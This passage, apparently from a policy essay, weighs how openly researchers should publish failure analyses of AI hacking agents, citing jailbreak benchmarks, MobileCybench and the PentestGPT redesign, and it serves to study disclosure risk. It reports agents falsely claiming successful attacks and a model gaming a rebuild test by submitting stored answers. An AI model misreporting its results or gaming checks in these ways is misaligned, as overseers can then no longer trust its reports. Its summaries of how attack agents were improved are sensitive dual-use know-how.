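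Bostrom notes that the danger sometimes comes from partial information, and that the remedy is then to provide more. The bakery's score of two out of ten, for example, looks reassuring until someone explains the folder names. An institute that keeps its explanation private may also have it wrong, and nobody outside can correct it.

Outsiders have further reason for suspicion because insiders benefit from secrecy. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to secrets gives people status and power, so they readily see publication as a threat to security. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that openness lets the public see some of what laboratories are working on, which it needs to hold them to account. Bostrom adds that convenient exceptions can weaken the norm of truthful reporting.

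There is little sign that teams now withhold details after careful thought. In Happe and Cito's audit, few of the teams that released neither code nor attack prompts gave security as the reason, and 44% of these teams mentioned that their work could be misused, compared with 70% of the rest. For most of the teams that withheld both, a reader cannot tell whether they were being cautious or never got round to tidying up their code.

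## The case for publishing a summary and restricting the rest

Tiered release combines a public summary with either vetted access to the sensitive details or a delay in publishing them. In the bakery example, the researchers could send the complete logs to another research team to check the diagnosis, and could publish the dictionary once newer models no longer needed it.

Vetted access lets someone outside the team check a finding without giving attackers the logs, so its value depends on who is approved. Delayed publication eventually gives everyone the details, so it protects people only if the danger shrinks in the meantime.

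Some security researchers already publish a summary and restrict the rest. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, comes with public files containing the protocol, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary figures. Peer reviewers and the affected companies can see the full transcripts in confidence. They can also receive a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint that stops matching if anyone alters the files. The fingerprint proves that every reader got the same data, but not that the researchers kept all their runs. The public files for *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* contain anonymised outcomes that outsiders can use to recompute the averages.

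### The disclosure ladder

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes formal rules for deciding what to publish. The rules are meant for research on whether AI systems are safe, but they fit failure analyses well because they separate openness about evidence from openness about capability. Navaie compares this to the practice of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not how they make the drug.

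The rules set four levels of disclosure. At L0, researchers publish their code, data and evaluation method with the aggregate results. At L1, they publish the same material but remove prompts, model weights or attack details that would add to a reader's abilities, and they log the reason. At L2, they share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders who agree to terms, such as people trying to replicate the result. At L3, they announce that the material exists, explain why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk has fallen or protections are in place.

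Navaie's ladder describes who may read something and when, so a team could choose a different rung for each of the five levels of detail. For the bakery, the team could release the scores, the stage and the categories of cause at L0, the transcripts at L2 and the dictionary at L3.

On its own, the ladder would let a team call any restriction a safety measure, so Navaie adds a review procedure. A committee considers each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. The members sign a form that covers five points:

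- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of the ladder applies
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider.

If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. If the committee approves it, the team publishes a log entry listing the level, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering and the names of the committee members. Anyone can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent or that the date has passed. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

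In Happe and Cito's audit, readers mostly could not tell whether a team that released nothing was being cautious or careless. A log entry would clear up that doubt. But an entry listing "changes that repaired the agent" would reveal that a repair exists, and a vaguer entry would give critics less to appeal against.

The procedure also takes time. Navaie asks less of exploratory work than of claims that someone will use to justify deploying a system. For those claims, a standing board must keep minutes. A company's safety team may replace the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, but claims about reducing catastrophic risk still need a named external reviewer. Navaie has tried the code's scoring scheme on eight published papers, but that exercise did not test the committee, and Navaie calls the whole code a proposal.

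### Public averages and controlled evidence

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) defend a similar arrangement for a benchmark. MLCommons is an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. The team sent 264 hazardous prompts to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques for getting around the models' safeguards. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

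MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade, plus averages across all eight models for each type of harm and each broad type of attack. It withholds the exact prompts, the templates and the code that applies them, but authorised auditors and trusted researchers can inspect the complete record under controlled conditions.

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding exact prompts. The prompts would save attackers work, especially against open-weight models, whose makers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. Developers could also train their models on published prompts. This second reason would apply even if nobody misused the prompts, so it also supports withholding some transcripts of offensive agents.

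Because nobody can take back a published result, the team judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to it, so the team expects to publish those in later versions. It is withholding them for now because its automated judges make too many errors for it to state a proper margin of error. That restriction is about accuracy rather than misuse, which a vague reference to "sensitive results" would have hidden.

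Maple and colleagues would still tell developers in general terms how a safeguard fails. This advice transfers poorly to offensive agents, because attackers would be the ones fixing the failures. The arrangement also depends on auditors reviewing the restricted material. The team reports that a member organisation of the consortium has reviewed the attack code so far, but a sceptic would want a reviewer from outside it.

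### MobileCybench

Zhang and colleagues had to make these choices for offensive agents. For *MobileCybench*, they had five coding agents attack 13 Android apps, either through a malicious app on the victim's phone or from outside with an ordinary user account. The agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and on the open-weight GLM-5.2. After each attack, automatic checks hidden from the agents tested whether it had broken one of the app's security rules. For example, no other app may change the location that a home-automation app reports, since a false location could unlock the front door. The team wrote 495 checks, and 124 of its 500 runs broke at least one rule.

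The team reported the 23 vulnerabilities it had uncovered to the apps' makers, who have so far confirmed 12 of them and fixed seven.

Zhang and colleagues released the testing software, the 13 app environments and all the checks. They also released tasks for five of the 23 vulnerabilities, which were already public. They withheld the agents' exploits and run logs, along with the remaining reference vulnerabilities, and promised to add the latter as fixes ship. (A reference vulnerability is a vulnerable copy of an app paired with a repaired one, which shows which flaw an exploit used.)

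| Level of detail | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Success rates for each agent, by type of attack and by access to the source code | Nothing |
| Stage where attempts stopped | 48 runs produced no usable exploit, and 317 produced one that broke none of the rules checked | Any finer account of individual runs |
| Categories of cause | Refusals by Anthropic's models in 66 runs | Details tied to undisclosed flaws |
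| Transcripts and prompts | Task prompts | Run logs and exploits |
| Changes that repaired the failure | None, since the team was measuring the agents rather than improving them | Nothing |

The table omits the testing software, the checks and the reference vulnerabilities because they describe the test and the apps, not why an agent failed. They have been released, so anyone can now run the same agents on the same apps and collect new logs. The team's 500 runs took 373.5 hours in total, with a median of 37 minutes. Three vulnerabilities accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, so someone who repeated the test would probably find some of the same flaws. Withholding the logs protects the apps' users from a ready-made exploit, but it doesn't prevent a determined attacker from making one.

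The team kept the exploits and logs secret because they could give attackers a way into the tested versions of the apps, not because readers might use them to repair a failing agent. That reason is strong for the 124 successful runs. It is weaker for the 317 runs whose exploits broke none of the rules, and those runs would teach readers the most about failure. Some caution about them is still justified, because the checks cover only the rules that the team thought of, and an apparently failed run may have found a real flaw that no check could detect.

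The refusals show that publishing the category of a failure's cause can be useful. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs with a surviving transcript, and Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though Anthropic had verified the team's account for security work. In 51 of the 66 affected runs, the log ended with the refusal. Readers therefore know that these two agents' scores reflect Anthropic's safeguards as well as the models' skill. Attackers also learn which agents refuse, but they could find that out by prompting the agents themselves.

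Some of the summary could also help attackers. The paper lists how many vulnerabilities the agents detected in each app, including some whose details remain secret. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, because it shows attackers where to look. A total across all 13 apps would have supported the main finding almost as well, though readers would have learned less about how much the results depended on a few weak apps.

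### Who vets, and who is left out

Someone has to decide who may read the restricted part, and academic teams are badly placed to do so. Happe and colleagues, who want AI companies to verify their customers, describe academics as having small budgets and strong incentives to publish. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that its team considered vetting people who asked for the attack framework but decided against it, "though not without reservation". The team judged that defenders' need to test AI systems independently outweighed the small help to attackers, since well-resourced attackers could build something similar. They acknowledged that this argument is weaker for typical attackers, who lack the expertise. They did restrict the text of verified harmful responses, which researchers can obtain only on request.

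Governments can also do the vetting, as the American government did for Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. It effectively barred all non-US nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). The order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to an earlier version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). About two weeks after the block, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*). Security leaders objected that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*).

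Those restrictions covered models, which are far more useful to an attacker than a report, so governments may have less reason to intervene over failure analyses. But the restrictions show that a vetting body can choose by nationality and leave out a public agency whose whole job is defence, and that the list can change quickly.

National law may keep some researchers out of a restricted group before any vetting starts. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), since September 2021 China has barred researchers from sharing details of a vulnerability with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher could therefore not take full part in a foreign group that exchanged transcripts containing undisclosed flaws.

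A small business such as the bakery loses little from being left out. Exclusion does more harm to organisations with skilled staff but few connections, such as a hospital network or a national security team in a poorer country, because people tend to vet those they already know or who work for institutions they have heard of. Independent critics may also find that the team whose claim they doubt controls the evidence. Charnock and colleagues, cited in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), argue that restricting outside evaluators makes them more likely to miss real problems and makes the public trust the results less. Letting someone other than the researchers choose the readers would partly remedy this. Biologists have also faced the question of who should choose the readers of papers on dangerous pathogens.

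### How restricted material leaks

Admitting more people reduces exclusion but makes leaks more likely. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a few members of a private online chat group gained access on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told the reporter that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. A leaked transcript would be harder to contain than access to a model, because a company can close accounts but can't recall copies.

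Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare defences. In July 2025 hackers used flaws in its SharePoint software to compromise more than 400 systems, and Microsoft investigated whether information had leaked from the programme. It then limited access for participants in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those participants now receive general written descriptions instead of sample exploit code (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). Microsoft thus reduced the detail without expelling the companies. The reporting requirement was also a more precise test than nationality, because it identified how the information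 might leak.

The programme is evidence that vetted sharing can last. By 2025 it had run for 17 years and had about 100 partners, and Microsoft had expelled a Chinese firm in 2012 for disclosing a sample exploit (Red Hot Cyber, 2025). But partners receive the details at most five days before the public, while readers of a restricted failure analysis might have to keep it secret for months or years. They would have less reason to be careful once the study was old.

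### Whether a restriction ends

A restriction can end on a fixed date. For *Exposed by Design* (2026), a researcher tested internet-facing servers that connect AI models to outside tools, and gave the maintainers 90 days before publishing each flaw. Of 68 reports, 19 had become public at the time of writing and 49 were still under embargo. With a deadline, a flaw can be published even if the maintainer never replies.

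A restriction can also end with an event, as it will for MobileCybench's remaining reference vulnerabilities. That event should be related to the danger. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to test agents' defences, is withholding its full set of attacks until the final version of the paper is public, but publishing the paper will not make the attacks any less useful to an attacker.

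Zhang and colleagues don't say what date or event would lead them to reconsider withholding their exploits and run logs. Navaie's form would have required them to say when they would reconsider. Their paper includes a shortened version of one exploit, but they still withhold the full version even though the app's maker has already fixed the flaw.

Delaying publication may be becoming less useful. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how companies should release AI models, argues that as AI makes flaws almost free to find, attackers will find them with or without disclosure, and defenders will keep an advantage only while they have a newer model. Similarly, withholding a diagnosis will delay attackers only briefly once they can cheaply diagnose their own agents.

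A vulnerability stops being dangerous when people install the fix, but no fix makes a failure analysis safe. The nearest equivalent is the point at which the models attackers can download no longer make the mistake. That point might be a long way off for a fault that persists from one generation to the next, as weak evasion did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests, and someone would have to retest newer models to know when it had come. Scientists could still use the transcripts then to check the original claim.

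## Does a published diagnosis help attackers?

Withholding a failure analysis protects people only if reading it would help an attacker improve an agent. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of moderately skilled people the same failing agent, showing the published diagnosis to only one group, and comparing the resulting agents. In the main studies of failing agents, the team that diagnosed the faults also repaired them, so the results indicate how much a repair helps people who already understand the fault. A stranger who had only read the diagnosis would probably gain less, whereas one who could download the repaired agent would gain about as much.

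### Repairs that worked

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) is the most thorough study of this kind. The researchers tested five open-source offensive agents on 104 web-hacking challenges from XBOW's benchmark, 13 practice machines, and GOAD, a simulated company network of five computers. They ran each agent with four models, the oldest being OpenAI's GPT-4o, and counted the best of three attempts.

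The team studied 200 transcripts of failed attempts, 40 from each agent. Two researchers sorted them by cause of failure separately, then settled their disagreements. They attributed 42% of the failures to capability gaps, where the agent chose a sensible approach but lacked the tools or knowledge to carry it out. They attributed the other 58% to planning problems, where the agent had what it needed and had already used its tools successfully, but managed the attack as a whole badly.

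Better tooling would have prevented a larger share of failures in short attacks than in long ones. On the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, it would have prevented 68% of the failures. On the simulated network, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures were planning problems that better tooling would not have prevented.

The team then tested the remedies. PentestGPT, one of the five agents, had solved 27% of the web challenges with GPT-4o. It solved 38% with better tooling and the same model, and 42% with GPT-5 and no repairs. An attacker who ignored the diagnosis and waited for GPT-5 would therefore have done better than one who acted on it and kept GPT-4o, though the second attacker could also have switched to GPT-5.

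Deng and colleagues then redesigned PentestGPT with better tooling and planning. In its strongest configuration, the new agent solved 91% of the web challenges, compared with 61% for the best earlier agent. It took full control of 12 of the 13 practice machines, compared with 9, and 4 of the 5 computers on the simulated network, compared with 2.

The gains came where the diagnosis had predicted. Using GPT-5.2, the two researchers started from a bare agent and added the improvements in turn. On the web challenges, better tooling raised the score from 54% to 68%, and better planning then raised it to 85%. On the simulated network, better tooling made no difference, but better planning raised the number of captured computers from two to four. After they improved planning, the rate of planning failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability gaps stayed the same. This is good evidence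 that they had found real causes of failure.

The redesigned agent also succeeded against targets with no published solutions. In a live hacking competition from May to August 2025, it broke into 10 of 13 newly released machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It failed on both machines in the hardest category.

Deng and colleagues released the agent's code, so their paper and its accompanying files reach the fifth level of detail, the changes that repaired the failure. An attacker can run the agent without reading the diagnosis. However, Happe and Cito (2026) point out in *Cochise* that the current PentestGPT runs on Anthropic's Claude Code and so works only with Anthropic's models, which Anthropic can monitor for misuse. Someone who wanted to use a downloaded model would first have to rework PentestGPT.

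### Separating the repair from the newer model

The table shows the share of the 104 web challenges that each agent solved in tests by Deng's team. The 27% figure comes from GPT-4o and the 91% figure from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that also had extended reasoning switched on, so the two are not a fair before-and-after comparison.

| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
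|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT before the redesign | 27% | 42% | 53% | 54% |
| Best earlier agent with that model | 39% | 49% | 61% | 60% |
| Redesigned agent | Not tested | Not tested | 85% | 91% |

Switching to a newer model, with no other changes, doubled the old PentestGPT's score from 27% to 54%. The redesign accounts for the remaining 37 points of the increase to 91%.

Compared on the same model, which is the fairest test, the redesigned agent beat the best earlier one by 24 points with GPT-5.2, 31 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 with Gemini 3 Pro. Early in 2026, the redesign therefore added more points than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which had added 12 to the best earlier agent. This weakens the argument that attackers gain more by waiting for the next model than by studying failures.

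Some of that advantage did not come from the diagnosis. The older agents ran with their original tooling and default settings, as the team acknowledges, and their builders might have got better results from them. A well-funded team that started afresh in late 2025 would probably have beaten agents from 2024 even without reading transcripts of failed runs.

Deng and colleagues also argue that older designs lose their value as models improve, because they compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. But differences between scaffolds have shrunk less than this argument suggests. The five agents' scores on the web challenges ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5, so the gap narrowed only from 12 points to 9. Four of the same agents were still 11 points apart with GPT-5.2.

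Cochise, another of the five agents, is the prototype whose success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with the models of late 2025, according to Happe and colleagues. The figure probably refers to a rate such as the number of user accounts the agent takes over per hour, which is how Happe and Cito now measure success, because a percentage can rise 16-fold only if it starts below about 6%. Even so, no repair in Deng's study produced a gain close to that size.

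Happe and Cito have since tested a 630-line version of Cochise, a third of the size of the next smallest agent they compared it with. They ran it on GOAD five times each with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The network has three domains, which are groups of computers under common administration. Each model captured at least one domain in every run and all three in three of its five runs. The average cost per compromised account was $0.11 with Gemini and $0.74 with Claude.

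The redesigned PentestGPT never captured the fifth computer on that network, the one that controls the rest, so Cochise, a much simpler agent, apparently did better a few months later. Newer models cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier version of Cochise captured only two of the five computers when Deng's team ran it with Gemini 3 Flash. Changes to Cochise or a longer time limit must also have contributed.

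### Two diagnoses from 2025

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (August 2025), Shao, Rani and colleagues promise "a detailed recipe" for building such agents, which is what opponents of publication worry about. They ran one agent with seven models on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, then had another AI model compare the transcripts with human experts' solutions and assign each failure to one or more of 21 categories. The most common cause was a lack of specialist knowledge.

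Stronger models failed less often and in fewer ways. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 of the challenges and Llama 4 Maverick solved 4. Varying one of the model's settings had a smaller effect. Claude's total moved between about 32 and 38, and the best results came from the settings that the agent's builders had already chosen. An attacker would have learned from the study to use a stronger model and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

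Knowledge gaps also often disappear with a new model, without anyone diagnosing them. The finding comes from a single agent and an AI judge, and all seven models are now well out of date.

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, followed the same sequence as Deng's team on a smaller scale. They tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and three purpose-built agents on seven kinds of task, from surveying a network to extending an intrusion, and sorted the recurring failures into broad types. No system completed any task that required reacting to events in real time. They then designed five improvements, each strengthening one ability the agents needed, and report that these significantly helped the purpose-built agents, especially on long attacks.

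Two teams have turned a diagnosis into a working repair. Huang and colleagues presented their work in 2025 at EMNLP, a language processing conference, but they studied agents from 2023 and 2024. Few attackers would build on those agents now, so the direct danger from that diagnosis has largely passed. Finding a fault and designing a remedy is standard engineering, and attackers don't need a paper to think of it.

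### How long a diagnosis stays useful

A diagnosis helps an attacker only while the attacker's model still makes the mistake. Lyptus Research, in a study reported by The Decoder, estimated the length of task that models can complete, using 291 offensive tasks and the time each takes a person. It estimates that this length doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 onwards and every 5.7 months from 2024, or more than fourfold a year at the recent pace. AISI also found a doubling every few months on its own narrower set of tasks, and recent models have exceeded that trend.

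These figures describe overall ability, and a particular fault can disappear sooner or later than the trend implies. Deng and colleagues expected capability gaps to fade and planning problems to remain, because planning problems come from the structure of a long attack. They concluded that fully autonomous penetration testing "remains distant". Two months later, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the AISI range that Happe and colleagues describe as having 32 steps. That is more than three times as long as the attacks in which planning problems dominated Deng's transcripts, although the two teams may count steps differently. The Last Ones was weakly defended, but GPT-6 Astra has since got through the hardened Zero Energy network.

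The diagnosis was accurate for the models Deng's team tested, but it seems to have stopped describing the best models within months. Some of the improvement may have come from AISI using a better scaffold than the ones in Deng's study. Other faults, such as the weak evasion that Irregular measured, last longer, so a good account of why agents get caught could still help an attacker a model generation later.

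Some apparent faults in an agent only reflect a limit on the length of its run. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, that an agent may use. When Lyptus raised the cap from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex went from completing tasks that take a person 3.1 hours to completing tasks that take 10.5 hours. AISI also found that higher caps change which tasks an agent can solve. An attacker whose agent fails because of the cap can pay for a longer run, and a published analysis that attributed the failure to the agent's planning would mislead them.

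Academic publishing also takes time, which works like an informal embargo. GPT-4o was almost two years old when Deng's team published the model's 27% score. AI companies can diagnose a model before they release it, so their analyses are more current and more useful to attackers than most university papers.

A diagnosis stays useful longest to attackers who use open-weight models, which Lyptus estimates are about 5.7 months behind closed ones. AISI's estimate is similar, and its tests show the gap has narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months for most of the year. If a fault disappears from the best closed models six months after a team describes it, it could persist in open-weight models for about a year. Happe and Cito add that scaffolds still make a considerable difference to smaller models, even though researchers working with the strongest models have been replacing complicated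 scaffolds with simple ones. A published repair that doesn't help GPT-6 Astra might still help a model that runs on someone's own hardware.

Techzine, summarising a Google threat report, describes a group affiliated with China that runs open-weight models on computers it has broken into, which hides its activity from the companies that monitor commercial models. Techzine also describes a growing trade in AI accounts, and an earlier campaign whose operators resold hijacked access at 40 to 60% below the retail price. Buyers can use recent closed models instead, so a published diagnosis helps them less as it ages.

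### What a reader can rebuild from text

Tiered release depends on a summary revealing much less than the prompts, code or repairs behind it. That is less likely to hold now that AI coding agents can turn a written description into working software. People could already do this. Huang and colleagues used PentestGPT's public code, but wrote their own versions of the other two purpose-built agents, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, from the published descriptions. Their version of AutoAttacker performed poorly, and it is hard to tell whether the original design or the copy was the problem.

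In October 2026 AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how well AI agents can rebuild a tool from its published paper. They chose biology because some developers of biological AI tools publish a paper but keep the code private, partly to prevent misuse. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild three such tools of increasing complexity. Each agent had training data, 12 hours with one graphics processor, and either the paper's abstract or its full text, but no internet access. The researchers then compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one measure of performance.

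The researchers ran each of four models three times on each of three tools with each of two amounts of text, for 72 attempts. The simplest tool's code has never been public, yet all four models averaged within 1% of the original's score or slightly above it. On the second tool, Claude Opus 5 beat the original, and the other three models averaged between 77% and 92% of its score when they had the full paper. No model convincingly rebuilt the third and most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well on it only by submitting a store of known answers instead of a working tool. Attempts cost between about $13 and $31 on average.

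Giving the models the full paper instead of just the abstract helped little overall. On the second tool, it raised the four models' average from 84.5% to 92.2% of the original tool's score. It made no useful difference on the first, and results for the third varied too much to tell. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers cannot control access to a tool's abilities just by withholding its code.

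That conclusion needs some qualification, because a tool that matches another on one measure is not a full copy, and the simplest tool's measure left little room for a poor result. The models may also have remembered published work from their training. The team's automated check found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts on the second tool, whose code is public, but in only 3 of 24 on the first. The researchers also supplied the training data, which an outsider might struggle to obtain. They suggest controlling access to data as a safeguard. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part, so a developer's safeguards can still block some attempts.

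Repairing an offensive agent is probably easier than any of these tasks. It requires no special training data, and a scaffold can be as short as Cochise's 630 lines. An attacker can also measure success by running the agent against freely available practice targets. How much a summary of a failure analysis would help depends on how specific it is. If the researchers in the bakery example published only that their agent misinterpreted something it had read, a coding agent would have little to work with. But if they published that it mistook Danish folder names for damaged text, the coding agent could write the dictionary in minutes, so withholding the original analysis would protect nobody.

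A team that wants to restrict a repair therefore also has to keep the published cause general. The biology experiment suggests that, at least for a fault with a simple remedy, this matters more than whether the team releases its code. Harder repairs may still require the details. Muthupandiyan's team found a clear limit at its most complex tool, and a thorough redesign like Deng's involves too many decisions to convey in one sentence.

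### What attackers have taken from public work

Attackers do use software that other people have released, as those in the NCSC's account did. Happe and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which someone used an open-source scaffold to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. In the same month, investigators documented JadePuffer, the first known case in which a language model carried out an entire ransomware operation, locking a victim's data and demanding payment.

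Other attackers need only a commercial product. According to flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a post on a security commentator's blog, the research group OALABS published the complete session logs of an amateur in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies. He typed short, misspelt instructions into Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex, and the agents found the weaknesses, wrote the attack code and ranked the stolen data by value. He probably wouldn't have read an academic study of planning failures, and he didn't need one to break in.

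Groups that build their own agents would have more use for a diagnosis. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's threat researchers caught an alleged Chinese espionage group using Google's Gemini model to design an automated penetration-testing framework for the early stages of an intrusion. Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous chain of attack against real targets, but its report covers only April to June, so this does not contradict the JadePuffer case. A group at this stage is roughly where the researchers who built agents in 2024 were, and is likely to run into some of the same failures.

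The group would have many other papers to read. A survey cited in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) lists 81 papers on penetration-testing agents published since 2023. One more analysis adds little unless it explains something the others missed. The group may not even have to read the papers, since Gemini could have been trained on some of them.

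Investigators can often identify the software an attacker ran, but reading a paper leaves no trace on a victim's computer. So although cases like the one in Thailand are good evidence that released tools reach attackers, a lack of similar cases involving failure analyses would be only weak evidence that attackers ignore them. Session logs like those from Addis Ababa could help, because they record what an attacker asked for and where the attacker's ideas came from, but investigators rarely obtain them.

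Happe and Cito defend releasing Cochise and a collection of its transcripts partly by arguing that malicious users usually pick up ready-made offensive tools instead of building their own. This is a better defence of publishing an analysis than of publishing an agent. Someone who wants a ready-made tool can download Cochise, but has no use for an explanation of why other tools fail. Happe and Cito also argue that Cochise is deliberately minimal and that its offensive ability comes from the underlying models, whose providers increasingly restrict access. Those restrictions don't apply to an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately.

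An analysis can also reach attackers indirectly, through the people who maintain open-source agents. A maintainer can read why agents fail, improve the software for legitimate testers and publish the new version, which an attacker can then download without having heard of the study. Deng and colleagues did every step themselves, from analyzing 200 failed transcripts to releasing an agent. If another team had published only the diagnosis, a maintainer might have taken the remaining steps, and that team would have had no say in it.

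## What defenders and policymakers learn from failure analyses

Attackers gain something from a published failure analysis, so publishing one makes sense only if other readers gain more. Researchers usually have defenders and policymakers in mind. These two groups make different decisions, few of which depend on seeing an agent's prompts or fixes.

### What each audience does with the information

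Attack Surface AI's newsletter article *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives one example for policymakers and one for defenders. If investigations showed that one model had greatly helped many attackers, a government could require extra safeguards or limit access to it. If tests showed that models were especially good at automating phishing, organisations could train their staff and tighten their email filters. Both examples depend on knowing what agents can do. Knowing why agents fail mainly helps policymakers and defenders decide how soon to act, because an obstacle that the next model will remove calls for faster action than one that has lasted for years.

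Organisations that run critical systems, such as hospitals and power grids, have more specific questions. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, they need to know where an agent would get in, what it would reach, how much of its activity their logs would show, and which of their controls would hinder it. These are sensible questions, though Irregular has an interest in raising them because it sells simulated attacks that answer them. A failure analysis from someone else's practice network answers only the last question, and only in part.

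The table gives a rough idea of what would help each reader.

| Reader | Decision | Useful detail |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a small business | Which weaknesses to fix first | Plain advice that an expert has drawn from the categories of cause |
| Security team at a large organisation | What to watch for and which controls to strengthen | Categories of cause, and logs showing what the attack looked like to the target |
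| Legislator or minister | Whether to require safeguards, and how soon | Checked scores, the stage where attempts stopped, and broad categories of cause |
| Government evaluator | Whether a published score is right | Transcripts and prompts |

The security team might also ask for transcripts, since these show what an agent does during an attack. But transcripts contain the agent's reasoning, which is the part most useful to someone trying to repair the agent. The target's logs record the agent's activity without its reasoning. Researchers could publish those logs, after removing anything that reveals an unfixed flaw, and withhold the transcripts.

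### Agents that claim too much

A policymaker who relies on headline scores needs to know who decided that an attempt had succeeded. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 20 software flaws made public between 2014 and 2023. They told each agent which flaw to exploit and what to bring back as proof, such as the contents of a particular file. Two of the agents worked alone, while the third, the original PentestGPT, proposed commands for a person to run. The team ran each agent three times per task with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, for a total of 360 runs.

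The agents reported success in 132 runs, but after reading all 360 transcripts, Yu and colleagues accepted only 69. They rejected claims without evidence, lucky guesses, and results an agent had reached without using the named flaw. The last rule can exclude harmful runs, because a company that loses a file is harmed whichever flaw the intruder used. The number of harmful runs may therefore be slightly above 69, but it is probably still far below 132.

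Suppose a ministry planned to require safeguards once agents could exploit known flaws in 30% of attempts. The rate was 37% according to the agents' own reports, which would trigger the rule, but 19% according to the audit, which would not. Real attackers can also try more than once. The best combination of agent and model succeeded in 32% of its runs but solved half of the tasks at least once in three tries. All of these percentages come from the same experiment, so a rule based on a "success rate" must specify which one it means and who checks it.

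Defenders who use offensive AI agents to test their own systems have a similar problem, because somebody has to investigate every time an agent wrongly reports a successful attack.

In the audit, Yu and colleagues also measured how far failed runs got by dividing each task into milestones and counting how many each run reached. PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 succeeded in only 25% of its runs but reached 56.5% of the milestones on average. Since a successful run counts as 100%, its failed runs must have reached about 42% of the milestones on average. A modest improvement could turn many of these failures into successes, which a policymaker who saw only the 25% success rate might not realize.

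Only 6% of the failures happened because the agent could not find the target. About three-quarters happened in the middle of the attack, when the agent had to confirm that the weak point was reachable or trigger the flaw. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was applying public knowledge of a flaw to a particular system. Staying unnoticed is therefore poor protection for a defender, and patching an old flaw works whatever the agent's faults are.

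The more detailed causes are somewhat uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled them separately, and their agreement score was 0.65, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A third expert helped settle the differences. The results are also specific to two models that are now well behind the best, so the 19% doesn't show what agents can do in December 2026.

A newer model does not reliably stop agents from falsely claiming success. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1, the share of failed runs containing such a claim fell from 32% to 7% for PentestGPT, but it rose from 81% to 90% for one of the other agents. It would therefore be unwise to stop checking agents' claims of success.

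Yu and colleagues end with four recommendations for people who build agents, each responding to causes of failure the team had diagnosed. Unlike Deng and colleagues, the team did not build the improved agent, so the recommendations are untested, but they could still help both legitimate testers and attackers. Defenders have to work out the implications on their own, and policymakers do not need the recommendations at all. The team could have published the audited scores, the stages and the broad causes, and sent the rest to makers of testing tools.

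### Scores that make an agent look weak

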